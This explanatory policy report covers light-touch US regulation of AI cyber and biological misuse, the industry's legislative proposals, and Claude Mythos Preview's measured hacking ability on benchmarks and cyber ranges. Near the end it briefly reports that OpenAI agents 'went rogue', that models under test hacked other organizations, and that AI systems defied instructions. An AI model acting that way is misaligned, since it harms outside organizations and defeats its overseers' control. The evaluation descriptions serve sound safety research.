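# Light-Touch Regulation of Cyber and Biological Threats from AI Models: What Is Proposed and What the Risks Are

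## What light-touch regulation is and which threats it concerns

Light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on voluntary action, disclosure or testing, and gives officials no general power to approve or refuse a model. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Many AI companies, and their allies in American politics, accept that the strongest models could help people attack computer systems or make biological weapons. They still oppose requiring a license, because they expect licensing to slow American developers and let Chinese ones catch up. Much of the disagreement is about when the government should step in. It can punish people after they do harm, require developers to look for dangerous abilities and report them, or hold a model back until an official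 consents. Stepping in earlier causes more delay and gives officials more discretion.

### Frontier, hosted and open-weight models

The rules in dispute mostly concern frontier models, which *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, defines as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. The models that fit this definition change as new ones are released, but a law needs a test that lawyers can apply. Most lawmakers use a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and some add a test based on the developer's revenue. The compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Sexton cites, counted at least 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025 and expects 239 above 10²⁶ by 2030, so a threshold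 that isn't updated will soon cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

A compute threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and at writing software, which is directly relevant to cyberattacks. Models of this type also do better when they work longer on a question, and a count of training operations doesn't measure that improvement. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever the size of a particular model.

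How a developer releases a model matters as much as its size. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a partner, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can watch for suspicious requests, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Researchers and small firms gain a good deal from this. But the developer can't see what users do with their copies, stop them from retraining the model to weaken its safeguards, or recall it. (A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, whether inside the model, around it or elsewhere in society.) A duty to monitor users therefore does little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, and testing has to happen before release to be of much use.

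### Why cyber and biological misuse

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Harm that a model causes by acting on its own is a separate problem with its own literature. Researchers judge how much a model adds to the danger by its uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available resources, such as a web search. An answer that looks alarming gives no uplift if the same person would have quickly found the same information in a library.

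Much of the relevant knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it is useful for both protection and attack. Programmers and intruders both need to find software flaws, whether to fix or exploit them. Vaccine researchers need to know how a virus infects people. A developer who removes all such knowledge from a model also takes it away from defenders.

Ball and Ramakrishnan put large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks that frontier systems may soon pose, and distinguish them from uses such as identity fraud, which they note are already illegal. Hacking and biological weapons are illegal too, so scale better explains the distinction. Fraudsters mostly harm a few people at a time and give the police repeated chances to catch them, whereas a single attack on a power grid or a single contagious outbreak could do damage far out of proportion to any punishment a court could impose.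 Concern about cyberattacks was already affecting business decisions by the spring of 2026, when, Sexton notes, OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting their latest models to selected organizations so that those organizations could patch their software first.

Cyber and biological threats differ in ways that matter for any rule. An attacker can try a cyberattack cheaply and immediately, see whether it worked, and try again. Defenders can often patch a flaw once they know of it, and the same model that would help an intruder find the flaw can help the software's maker find it sooner. But many hospitals, utilities and small firms install updates late, and updates can't recover stolen data.

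A biological attack demands more of the attacker than a cyberattack does. Besides knowledge, the attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and may fail or be noticed at each stage. But if the attack succeeds, the harm may be irreversible. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, and a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software patch takes to reach a server.

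Cyberattacks happen often, so regulators can learn from real incidents and tighten rules that prove too weak. With biological threats, there may be no small incidents to learn from, and regulators would have to rely on tests and laboratory trials that only approximate a real attempt. However, they can impose controls at physical points such as suppliers and laboratories, while a hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Someone could therefore consistently favor light-touch regulation for one threat and stricter regulation for the other.

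### What the law already covers

Cyber and biological attacks are already crimes in the United States, even without an AI statute. The main law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), makes it a federal offense to break into a computer and take information, to damage one intentionally by sending it code, or to extort money by threatening such damage. It also covers attempts and conspiracies, and in practice it protects almost any computer with an internet connection. The law applies equally if the offender had a model write the code. The main difficulty is catching offenders, many of whom work from countries that will not hand them over.

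The law on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 175, allows prosecutors to act earlier, before an attack, if they find out about the preparations. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, and so can anyone who attempts or threatens to. A lesser offense, with a maximum of ten years, covers possession of an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

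Controls on dangerous pathogens are the most preventive part of existing law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires a laboratory to register before it holds, uses or transfers any agent or toxin on an official list. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. The program covers only materials, so it does not apply to advice from an AI model.

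Civil liability is the least certain of the four. An injured person can sue the attacker, who may be unidentified or have no money, and might also sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. It is unsettled how far that duty of care extends. Ball and Ramakrishnan, describing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed such a duty on frontier developers, leave open whether the bill would have created the duty or only written down an existing one. A plaintiff would have to show uplift, meaning that the model made a difference, and that the attacker's own crime did not relieve the developer of responsibility. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue a hacker but expressly bars claims under it for the negligent design of software. Although no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, the prospect of a lawsuit may still make developers more careful.

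Apart from the pathogen controls and the offenses of preparing a biological weapon, then, most of this law acts after the harm.

### Six degrees of intervention

Lawmakers who want more than this can choose among several positions. In rising order of intervention, starting from the law as it stands, they are:

1. Punishing the misuser. The law leaves the model alone and pursues the person, as 18 U.S.C. 1030 does with hackers.
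2. Voluntary testing. A developer may let officials examine a model before release, and may decline. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, offers developers such a review, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).
3. Compulsory disclosure. Developers must publish or report what they know about a model's risks. California's SB 53, in Sexton's summary, requires incident reports and transparency reports that include risk assessments.
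4. Compulsory testing without a veto. The developer must submit the model for tests, but officials cannot stop its release. OpenAI proposed this in a blueprint of June 2026.
5. Blocking through a court. Officials who want to stop something must persuade a judge. American merger law works like this: the Justice Department cannot forbid a merger on its own authority and has to sue.
6. Prior approval. Nothing reaches the public until an official body consents, which is how the United States treats new medicines.

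In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for testing AI models. It evaluates models to inform policymakers and, according to Sexton, works voluntarily with some developers on deeper analysis and safety checks.

"Light touch" covers measures ranging from punishing people who misuse a model to mandatory testing that gives officials no veto, since in all of these the developer decides whether to release the model. Letting officials ask a court to block a release is a borderline case, because the judge decides. Usage varies, and people sometimes stretch the phrase to cover having no rules at all. The blogger thezvi objected to this in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* in May 2025, just after a House committee proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for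 ten years. Passing a light-touch federal regime that overrides state law (preemption), thezvi wrote, would be very different from overriding state law and putting nothing in its place.

### The phrase in American politics

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once favored regulation at the strict end of this scale. In Senate testimony in May 2023, he proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those whose capabilities could pose significant risks (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*).

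Altman testified again on May 8, 2025, before a committee that saw the problem differently. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, borrowed the language of 1990s internet policy. He said Washington had then chosen a style of regulation that was "intentionally and decisively a light touch", and that Congress should do the same for AI, according to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). His evidence was that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. This comparison is weaker support than it seems, because Cruz named the shale boom as one of the two causes of the gap, and internet rules had nothing to do with shale.

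Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU into "a heavy handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Brad Smith of Microsoft agreed that preapproval requirements would slow innovation. As Sexton describes it, however, the EU's AI Act is much closer to compulsory disclosure than to prior approval: it makes frontier developers publish documentation, and it gives them cybersecurity and reporting duties if their models pose a "systemic risk". Cruz also called California's SB 1047 a department of motor vehicles for AI models and said that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. The final version, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, would have asked developers for safety plans and reasonable care, and let the state's attorney general seek damages if they fell short.

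Altman's reasons concerned limits on training data, data centers and chips, products that people want to use, and standards that come too early. In his answer, he did not mention weapons or the narrower 2023 idea of requiring a license only for the riskiest models.

A few minutes later Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. "No," Altman said. "I think some policy is good." He added that policy could easily go too far, and that he had grown more afraid of this as he learned how the world works. Altman therefore rejected both government preapproval and pure self-regulation, but left open what should lie between them. Press accounts blurred his position. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that the executives had urged a "hands-off approach" and that Altman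 had called it disastrous to make developers vet their own systems before release. According to the official transcript, he said that about requiring government approval, which is a much stronger measure.

When President Trump signed the June 2026 order, NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported a desire within the administration to "take a light touch in regulating tech companies". On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A task force followed in October, with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

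Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis. Kupor and other officials expect to rely partly on securities law, because they think outside audits and reports to company boards carry legal consequences that rival government oversight. That seems optimistic for these two threats. Securities law protects investors from false statements, but a company can describe a danger accurately to its investors and still leave everyone else exposed to it. The administration is also divided. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews, while David Sacks, an influential outside adviser, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon are wary of anything that might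 slow development.

On November 19, 2026, Trump told leaders of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Reports differ on one word of what he said next. Bloomberg's story, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would aim the remark at international rules and leave more room for American ones. In both versions, he then rejects "anything to control and stifle SI", short for super intelligence, his preferred name for AI.

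## OpenAI's blueprint: compulsory testing without a power to block releases

On June 2, 2026, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page plan for federal legislation. It was one of the first complete proposals from a frontier developer. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and models that escape human control. OpenAI wrote that voluntary commitments and company policies are not enough, and that elected governments should make the rules. Its central proposal is compulsory testing, but the developer would still decide whether to release each model.

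### The duties, step by step

OpenAI proposes that Congress base a national law on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A developer would evaluate its model for severe risks, add safeguards, and explain why the remaining risk is under control. It would also publish a safety framework describing how it tests for severe risks and decides on releases, and then report on what it did. It could redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published.

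Every year, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the rules and its own framework. It would have to report critical safety incidents, such as dangerous behavior by a released model or unauthorized access to model weights (another name for the parameters). It would also have to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and dishonest employees, because a thief with a copy could run the model unmonitored. Employees who raise concerns would be protected from retaliation, and companies would get no blanket immunity from lawsuits.

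OpenAI wants Congress first to make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI's staff would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. They could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide whether to release the model.

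Two rules would limit the delay. CAISI would have a fixed period for each evaluation, and if it didn't finish in time for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A new version would need another evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold, so developers could keep making small updates. OpenAI gives no figure for either the period or the threshold. Federal agencies would have some leverage as customers, since they would refuse to run frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation.

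Once the federal framework is in place, Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks. States would still make rules on matters such as child protection, electricity and AI education.

### How much the test would bind

Mandatory testing can change what a developer does even if the government can't block a release. A company's board, insurers and large customers would find it hard to ignore a published warning from government scientists, and an injured plaintiff could cite it in court. Testing would also show security agencies early what a model can do. The pressure from a warning is weakest when a rival is about to release a similar model, and it can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

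The deadline weakens the test further. Khan (2026) reviewed the plan provision by provision in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and concluded that the test is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. Congress could therefore make the test ineffective without repealing it, by underfunding CAISI. Several developers could have the same effect by accident if they released models in the same month. Congress could let CAISI pause the deadline when it finds a specific danger, but that would amount to a temporary veto.

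Khan also objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the evaluation duties, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on it. Defining a reportable incident may be just as hard. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition. The audits are also weak, because a developer can write itself an undemanding framework and easily comply with it. Khan suggests that developers confidentially file an unredacted report with a regulator, who could check what the public version leaves out.

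Khan's most serious objection is that if Congress overrides state law before CAISI has working tests, companies will be free of the state rules and not yet subject to a functioning federal one. The override would displace rules that are already in force in California. OpenAI makes preemption conditional on a comprehensive federal framework, but it expects the compulsory test to wait until CAISI is ready, which could be years after the statute passes. A bill could close the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests begin.

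### Altman's lobbying and the Speaker's "light touch"

Altman took the plan to Capitol Hill on June 3. *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026) reports that he opposed any requirement for government approval and asked for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, including money for scientists who specialize in cybersecurity and biological weapons. An earlier version of the story said that companies did not have to change their products after a test and that Altman wanted to keep that policy.

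Altman met leaders of both parties, including Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Johnson told CNBC that they had discussed a "light touch" framework to head off some of AI's harms, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The same article presented the visit as an effort to keep Trump's review voluntary, which is only partly right, since OpenAI's plan would eventually make a review compulsory. Altman told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile Trump's order with OpenAI's recommendations, including mandatory review (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). A day earlier he had written that the order "gets the balance right", according to UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the voluntary review is a first stage, but they would place very different obligations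 on a reluctant developer.

Other lawmakers were less welcoming. When Semafor asked whether Congress could pass anything that year, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, answered, "It's June." One person familiar with the industry's thinking said companies were growing impatient because states were moving ahead of Congress. OpenAI was also encouraging important states to pass uniform laws that would together serve as a national standard, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*.

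### The argument in six premises

The industry's case against a veto depends on six factual premises, most of them from OpenAI and the rest from other companies, trade groups and think tanks. The industry argues that a licensing office would judge badly and slowly, that it would prevent little harm that other measures would not, and that one national rule should replace the states' rules. Each premise may be true for cyberattacks and false for biological weapons, or the reverse.

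#### Premise 1: The government lacks the skill to license models

A licensing official has to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and the government employs few people who can judge that. Google, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), wrote that frontier AI is moving "too fast for traditional bureaucracy", and that a body outside government could pay market salaries. An unskilled official could hold back a harmless model or, worse, approve a dangerous one and make everyone else less watchful.

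But the shortage of skill is partly a result of budgets. OpenAI itself notes that the government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and experts in defense against biological weapons. Khan thinks the government still lacks access to models, up-to-date methods and the developers' talent, but could acquire all of them. Government assessors would have only about five frontier developers to examine, so they might even work faster than the private assessment industry that OpenAI wants to create. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly argues that governments can build on existing industry practice.

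If CAISI could run OpenAI's compulsory test, it would also have most of the skill needed to decide whether to refuse a license. So the premise that CAISI lacks this skill counts against licensing now, but will count for less as CAISI improves. The decision on licensing should depend on CAISI's record: whether it finds dangers that developers missed, whether it finishes on time, and how many of its warnings are false alarms.

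#### Premise 2: Delay costs innovation and ground to China

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argued in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an article from his office, that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing innovation will let China write the rules for the next century. Models improve so quickly that even a short delay could matter. While an American model awaits release, customers abroad may build their products on a Chinese one and may not switch back.

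However, Liccardo was responding to a proposed moratorium on building data centers, which would hold up the whole industry for far longer than a review of one finished model. Trump's order asks for a review of up to 30 days, during which the developer can go on training its next model, so the review would delay sales more than research. Congress could also set a deadline for deciding on a license, as OpenAI proposes for a test, and count a missed deadline as approval. The premise is therefore a good argument against slow or open-ended approval, but a weaker one against a quick veto.

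Deciding the question requires knowing how many days reviews add, how large the American lead is, and whether customers leave during the wait. There are already two cases to study. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the US government intervened in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, once with Anthropic's and once with OpenAI's.

#### Premise 3: Repeated small releases teach safety

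OpenAI wants any test to allow iterative deployment, its term for releasing slightly better models every few months. Testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will try. Frequent releases let a developer see how people abuse a model while it is still fairly weak, and improve the safeguards before the next one. Holding models back could lead to a bigger jump in ability at the next release, with less experience of how to handle it.

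For this to work, the developer must notice the misuse, the early harm must be small, and the developer must be able to withdraw or repair the model. Attempts to use a hosted model for ordinary hacking often meet these conditions. A biological attack might meet none of them, and a developer can never withdraw an open-weight model. A small update can also bring a large change in ability, which is presumably why OpenAI would require a new evaluation above a threshold.

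Useful evidence here would be a record of how many safeguard failures were discovered only after release and how much damage people did before the developer responded. If careful testers could have found most of these failures beforehand, there would be little reason to rely on public use to find them.

#### Premise 4: Defenders gain as well as attackers

During his week in Washington, Altman spoke of "getting cyber tools into the hands of trusted defenders". If officials delay the release of a model that finds software flaws, defenders such as hospital security staff have to wait for it along with criminals, who may already have another model. OpenAI accepts that attackers will benefit too, and wants the government to invest so that defenses improve faster.

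But defenders can benefit from a model without a public release. Under vetted access, a developer makes a model's riskier abilities available only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Officials could allow this while blocking general release. Microsoft recommends using the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target, so in its view some delay helps defenders.

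Organizations benefit from a head start on replacing their encryption, for example, because it takes time. In December 2026, the National Security Agency announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Microsoft and other companies then urged organizations around the world to adopt stronger encryption quickly, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

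For cyberattacks, researchers can compare how long defenders take to install a fix with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. If most victims are attacked before they install the fix, having the same model as the attackers does little to protect them. The premise that shared access protects defenders is harder to defend in biology, because vaccines reach people slowly. Evidence on biological threats will have to come mostly from trials of uplift and from how fast manufacturers can produce countermeasures.

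#### Premise 5: Existing safeguards and law cover much of the risk

NetChoice, a technology trade association, makes the legal part of this argument in its account of a congressional task force under Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Many possible harms, such as cyber theft, are already illegal, so NetChoice considers new laws on them unnecessary and would give police and regulators more resources instead. An attacker also has to get past developers' own safeguards and every other obstacle to an attack, so a government veto might remove only a small part of the remaining risk.

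The main weakness is that criminal law mostly applies after harm has occurred, and a developer can weaken safeguards that it adopted voluntarily. Industry support for the premise is also limited. Google uses the "already illegal" argument for everyday AI applications but wants separate rules for frontier models because of the threats they pose to national security. OpenAI also wants new legislation. By June 2026, Obernolte was preparing a federal bill on AI with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

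Still, existing measures may cover more of the risk than critics assume. This depends on how often skilled testers get past the safeguards, whether the most careless developer's safeguards are nearly as good as the best developer's, and how often police catch people misusing a model before they do serious damage.

#### Premise 6: A patchwork of state rules burdens firms without adding safety

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A company that sells the same model in every state may have to prepare several versions of the same report, and the strictest state can end up setting policy for the rest. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) similarly argues that states should not regulate large frontier models beyond their own borders.

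Another argument for federal control does not depend on cost. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress rather than the states to control frontier AI because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. But they also want Congress to act decisively, so their argument does not particularly support a light touch.

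OpenAI undercuts the complaint about cost by saying that the three state laws share common requirements. If they do, obeying all three should cost little more than obeying one. Khan is less sure that the existing rules fit together, and points to differences in definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. But until Congress acts, the alternative to several state laws is no binding American rules of this type. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told reporters in June that states would have to act in the meantime. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard is possible.

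Companies could help settle whether additional state laws are expensive to follow by publishing what each one costs them. The claim that these laws add no safety would be false if one state's reports or investigations revealed a danger that other states had missed.

### Google's standards body and the Cato Institute's case

Google would give the main role to a new organization that the industry pays for and a federal agency oversees. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new organization's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Each developer would publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed the framework, and confirm that it had done so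 before releasing a materially new model. Auditors would start judging the models themselves against common standards once those standards existed.

Google's plan is lighter than OpenAI's in some ways. The early audits would cover procedure, companies could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, and the final report would go confidentially to the new organization. Under OpenAI's plan, a public agency would test the model and the developer would have to disclose the findings. However, the financial regulators that Google cites can make binding rules, so a strong version of its organization could eventually do more than CAISI could under OpenAI's plan. Google has been unclear on this point. The company's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary".

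Outside critics have mostly asked who would control such a body. When AI executives made a standards proposal to the G7, the group of large advanced economies, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommended accepting it on condition that governments and civil society take part and that the results be enforceable. Those conditions seem sensible for Google's plan too, because an industry body with excellent engineers can still be reluctant to hold up a product that its largest funder wants to sell.

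Cato's technology analyst, Juan Londono, favors an approach closer to self-regulation. In October he called a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, though he thought it left questions open (Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). After the midterms, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono (2026)) argued that members who want heavy-handed rules will have to get them past a presidential veto, which creates an opportunity for light-touch legislation that deals with the core concerns. He may well be right about the politics, but a president's willingness to sign a bill is not evidence that it would stop an attack.

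On the merits, Londono argued in the Washington Examiner that lawmakers should avoid rigid rules that could stifle a technology before anyone fully understands its benefits, though he said light touch does not mean doing nothing. He also warned that a government that tightens the rules now will probably tighten them again with every stronger model. This is a fair worry about rules that name particular techniques or fixed thresholds. It applies less to a duty to test, since officials can revise the tests as models change.

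### Altman's shift and Microsoft's call for a power to halt releases

By July, Altman's own position had changed. He was proposing an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply, according to Axios. On July 29, he said on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). He said this after two of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had "gone rogue". In an August 10 letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026), members of Congress cited incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models under test had hacked other organizations, and demanded public hearings with the companies' chief executives.

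Those incidents were not misuse, because nobody had told the models to do harm. But they matter for the design of a test because they happened before release, when neither OpenAI's proposed evaluation nor a license to release would necessarily have taken effect. Altman's remark is also hard to reconcile with the premise that delay is too harmful. If slowing development can be worthwhile, delay alone is not enough reason to reject a veto. In Semafor's account, however, he did not endorse a license or any particular bill.

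Microsoft went further on December 8, 2026. Its president, Brad Smith, called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models and compared the proposed authority to the Food and Drug Administration's power over medicines, Reuters reported. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the government could halt any frontier release it considered too dangerous. Microsoft's paper describes powers ranging from asking for more information or safeguards to setting conditions on deployment and, if necessary, restricting access to computing power. Its strictness in practice would depend on whether a developer must wait for an answer or may release the model unless officials object.

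Brad Smith (2026), in *AI safety can't wait*, justified the change by pointing to AI systems that had defied instructions that year and to AI-enabled cyberattacks that had taken down services. Microsoft's other requests include identity checks on cloud providers' customers and better incident response, according to *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026). Reuters describes the proposal as consistent with Smith's 2023 call for a licensing agency. The proposal is less consistent with his May 2025 Senate testimony, where he agreed that preapproval would slow innovation.

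Constantin reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from the compulsory tests, to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet. Yet testing before release matters most for these models. The exemption does more damage the closer open-weight models get to the frontier, because officials are then less likely to have already seen similar abilities in hosted models.

### What commercial interest explains

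All these companies stand to gain or lose from the rules they propose. Rozen noted that federal requirements could reduce profits by slowing releases or forcing companies to change their products, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman lobbied against approvals. Companies can also profit from supporting regulation. Large developers already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated process, and Axios reports that critics fear the rules will entrench them. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses Microsoft of trying to keep smaller rivals from catching up. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's plan because audits and evaluations would burden any startup that reached the frontier.

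If a company's interest can explain both opposition to rules and support for them, we can't use it to judge which rules are good. It also doesn't reliably predict what a company will propose. Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares in the same week that Altman was in Washington, and about a week later it proposed that the government be able to block releases. Interest is a reason to check the claims that only the companies can document, especially how much delay a review causes, what compliance costs, and how often their safeguards fail. Lawmakers could require companies to hand over their records on these points before deciding how light the rules should be.

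## Claude Mythos and the growth of AI hacking ability

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, largely because it was so good at attacking software. The model has since become the best-documented case of AI hacking ability. Anthropic gave it first to organizations that maintain widely used software, which also allows a test of the industry's argument that such models help defenders as well as attackers.

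### How researchers measure hacking ability

The simplest test is an isolated capture-the-flag challenge. Researchers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a deliberately weak system, and the model passes if it breaks in and retrieves the text. These challenges are easy to score and are graded by difficulty, so they are useful for comparing models. But each one tests only one or two skills, and the model can assume that a way in exists. An intruder in a real company has to combine dozens of steps without knowing whether a way in exists.

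Other tests use real software flaws. They involve two abilities, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates. The first is finding a flaw, meaning an error that somebody could abuse. The second is exploiting it, which means working out how to use the error to make the program do something its makers never intended. Attackers need both abilities. Defenders mainly need the first, although a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

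Most of these tests measure exploitation, including some that people describe as tests of finding. In CyberGym, for example, the model receives a description of each of 1,507 past flaws and has to make the program crash. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) calls CyberGym a vulnerability-finding benchmark and reports that models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. That is very fast improvement, but a model that starts from a description has skipped much of the search. Test conditions can also be easier than real ones. ExploitGym, a test built on 898 real flaws, runs the software with the standard protections around it switched off.

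A cyber range is a simulated network whose weaknesses form a route from first entry to full control. The model gets an objective and has to find the whole route. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI cyber abilities since 2023, uses two ranges, and no one defends either of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the ranges also lack the usual defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The testers give the model access to the network at the start, while a real attacker would have to obtain it first.

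Researchers also measure a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete, which puts very different tasks on one scale. AISI estimates that its main range would take a person 20 hours, though the model may take much more or less time. The measure also ignores stealth, and the ability to do 20 hours of human work on a network with no defenders is of little use where defenders would notice the intruder after ten minutes.

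Results also depend on the scoring rule. AISI reports how often a model succeeds per attempt, while OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, scores its own ranges by letting the model try 16 times. Either rule can be appropriate, depending on the attack. A criminal who attacks thousands of badly defended firms can tolerate many failures, but someone attacking a single well-guarded target may get only a few tries before the defenders react.

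### What Anthropic and AISI measured

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company said the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to a summary in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS. In a test on the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working exploits, compared with two in several hundred attempts by its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, according to a secondary account, mythos.one's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, written for Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said they were less worried by the model's skill at finding flaws than by its ability to build complete attacks out of them, which they gave as one of the main reasons for restricting the release.

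AISI's results support the same conclusion. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI limited the computing available for each attempt, and performance was still rising at the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more computing might do better.

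The model failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial machinery. AISI could not tell from its tests whether Mythos Preview threatened well-defended networks, but it concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. That is worrying because many hospitals and small firms are weakly defended.

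In June 2026, Senator Warner made a stronger claim. He said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him privately that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorized test. The NSA has published no such statement, as IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out. A real classified network should be much harder to attack than AISI's ranges. But Warner's summary of the briefing leaves out what access the testers gave the model and whether anyone was trying to stop it, so it can't answer the question that AISI's tests left open.

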